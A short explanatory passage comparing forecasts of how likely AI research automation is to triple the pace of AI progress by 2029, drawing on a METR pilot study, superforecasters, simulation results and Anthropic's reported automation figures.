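In a 2025 METR pilot study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent is much higher, but their simulation starts from full automation, whereas METR's forecasters had to consider whether AI would automate enough research in time. Multiplying the 60 per cent by Greenblatt's 2026 estimate of just under 30 per cent for full automation by the end of 2028 gives about 17 per cent, close to the experts' answer (own calculation). This leaves out speed-ups from partial automation and additional chips.

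The pilot forecasts are now dated, because they came before Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the automation of its research. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. Both are reasons to put the chance of a threefold speed-up above the superforecasters' 8 per cent. However, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, so a tripling by 2029 would require the next rounds of automation to have a much larger effect than the company has seen so far.
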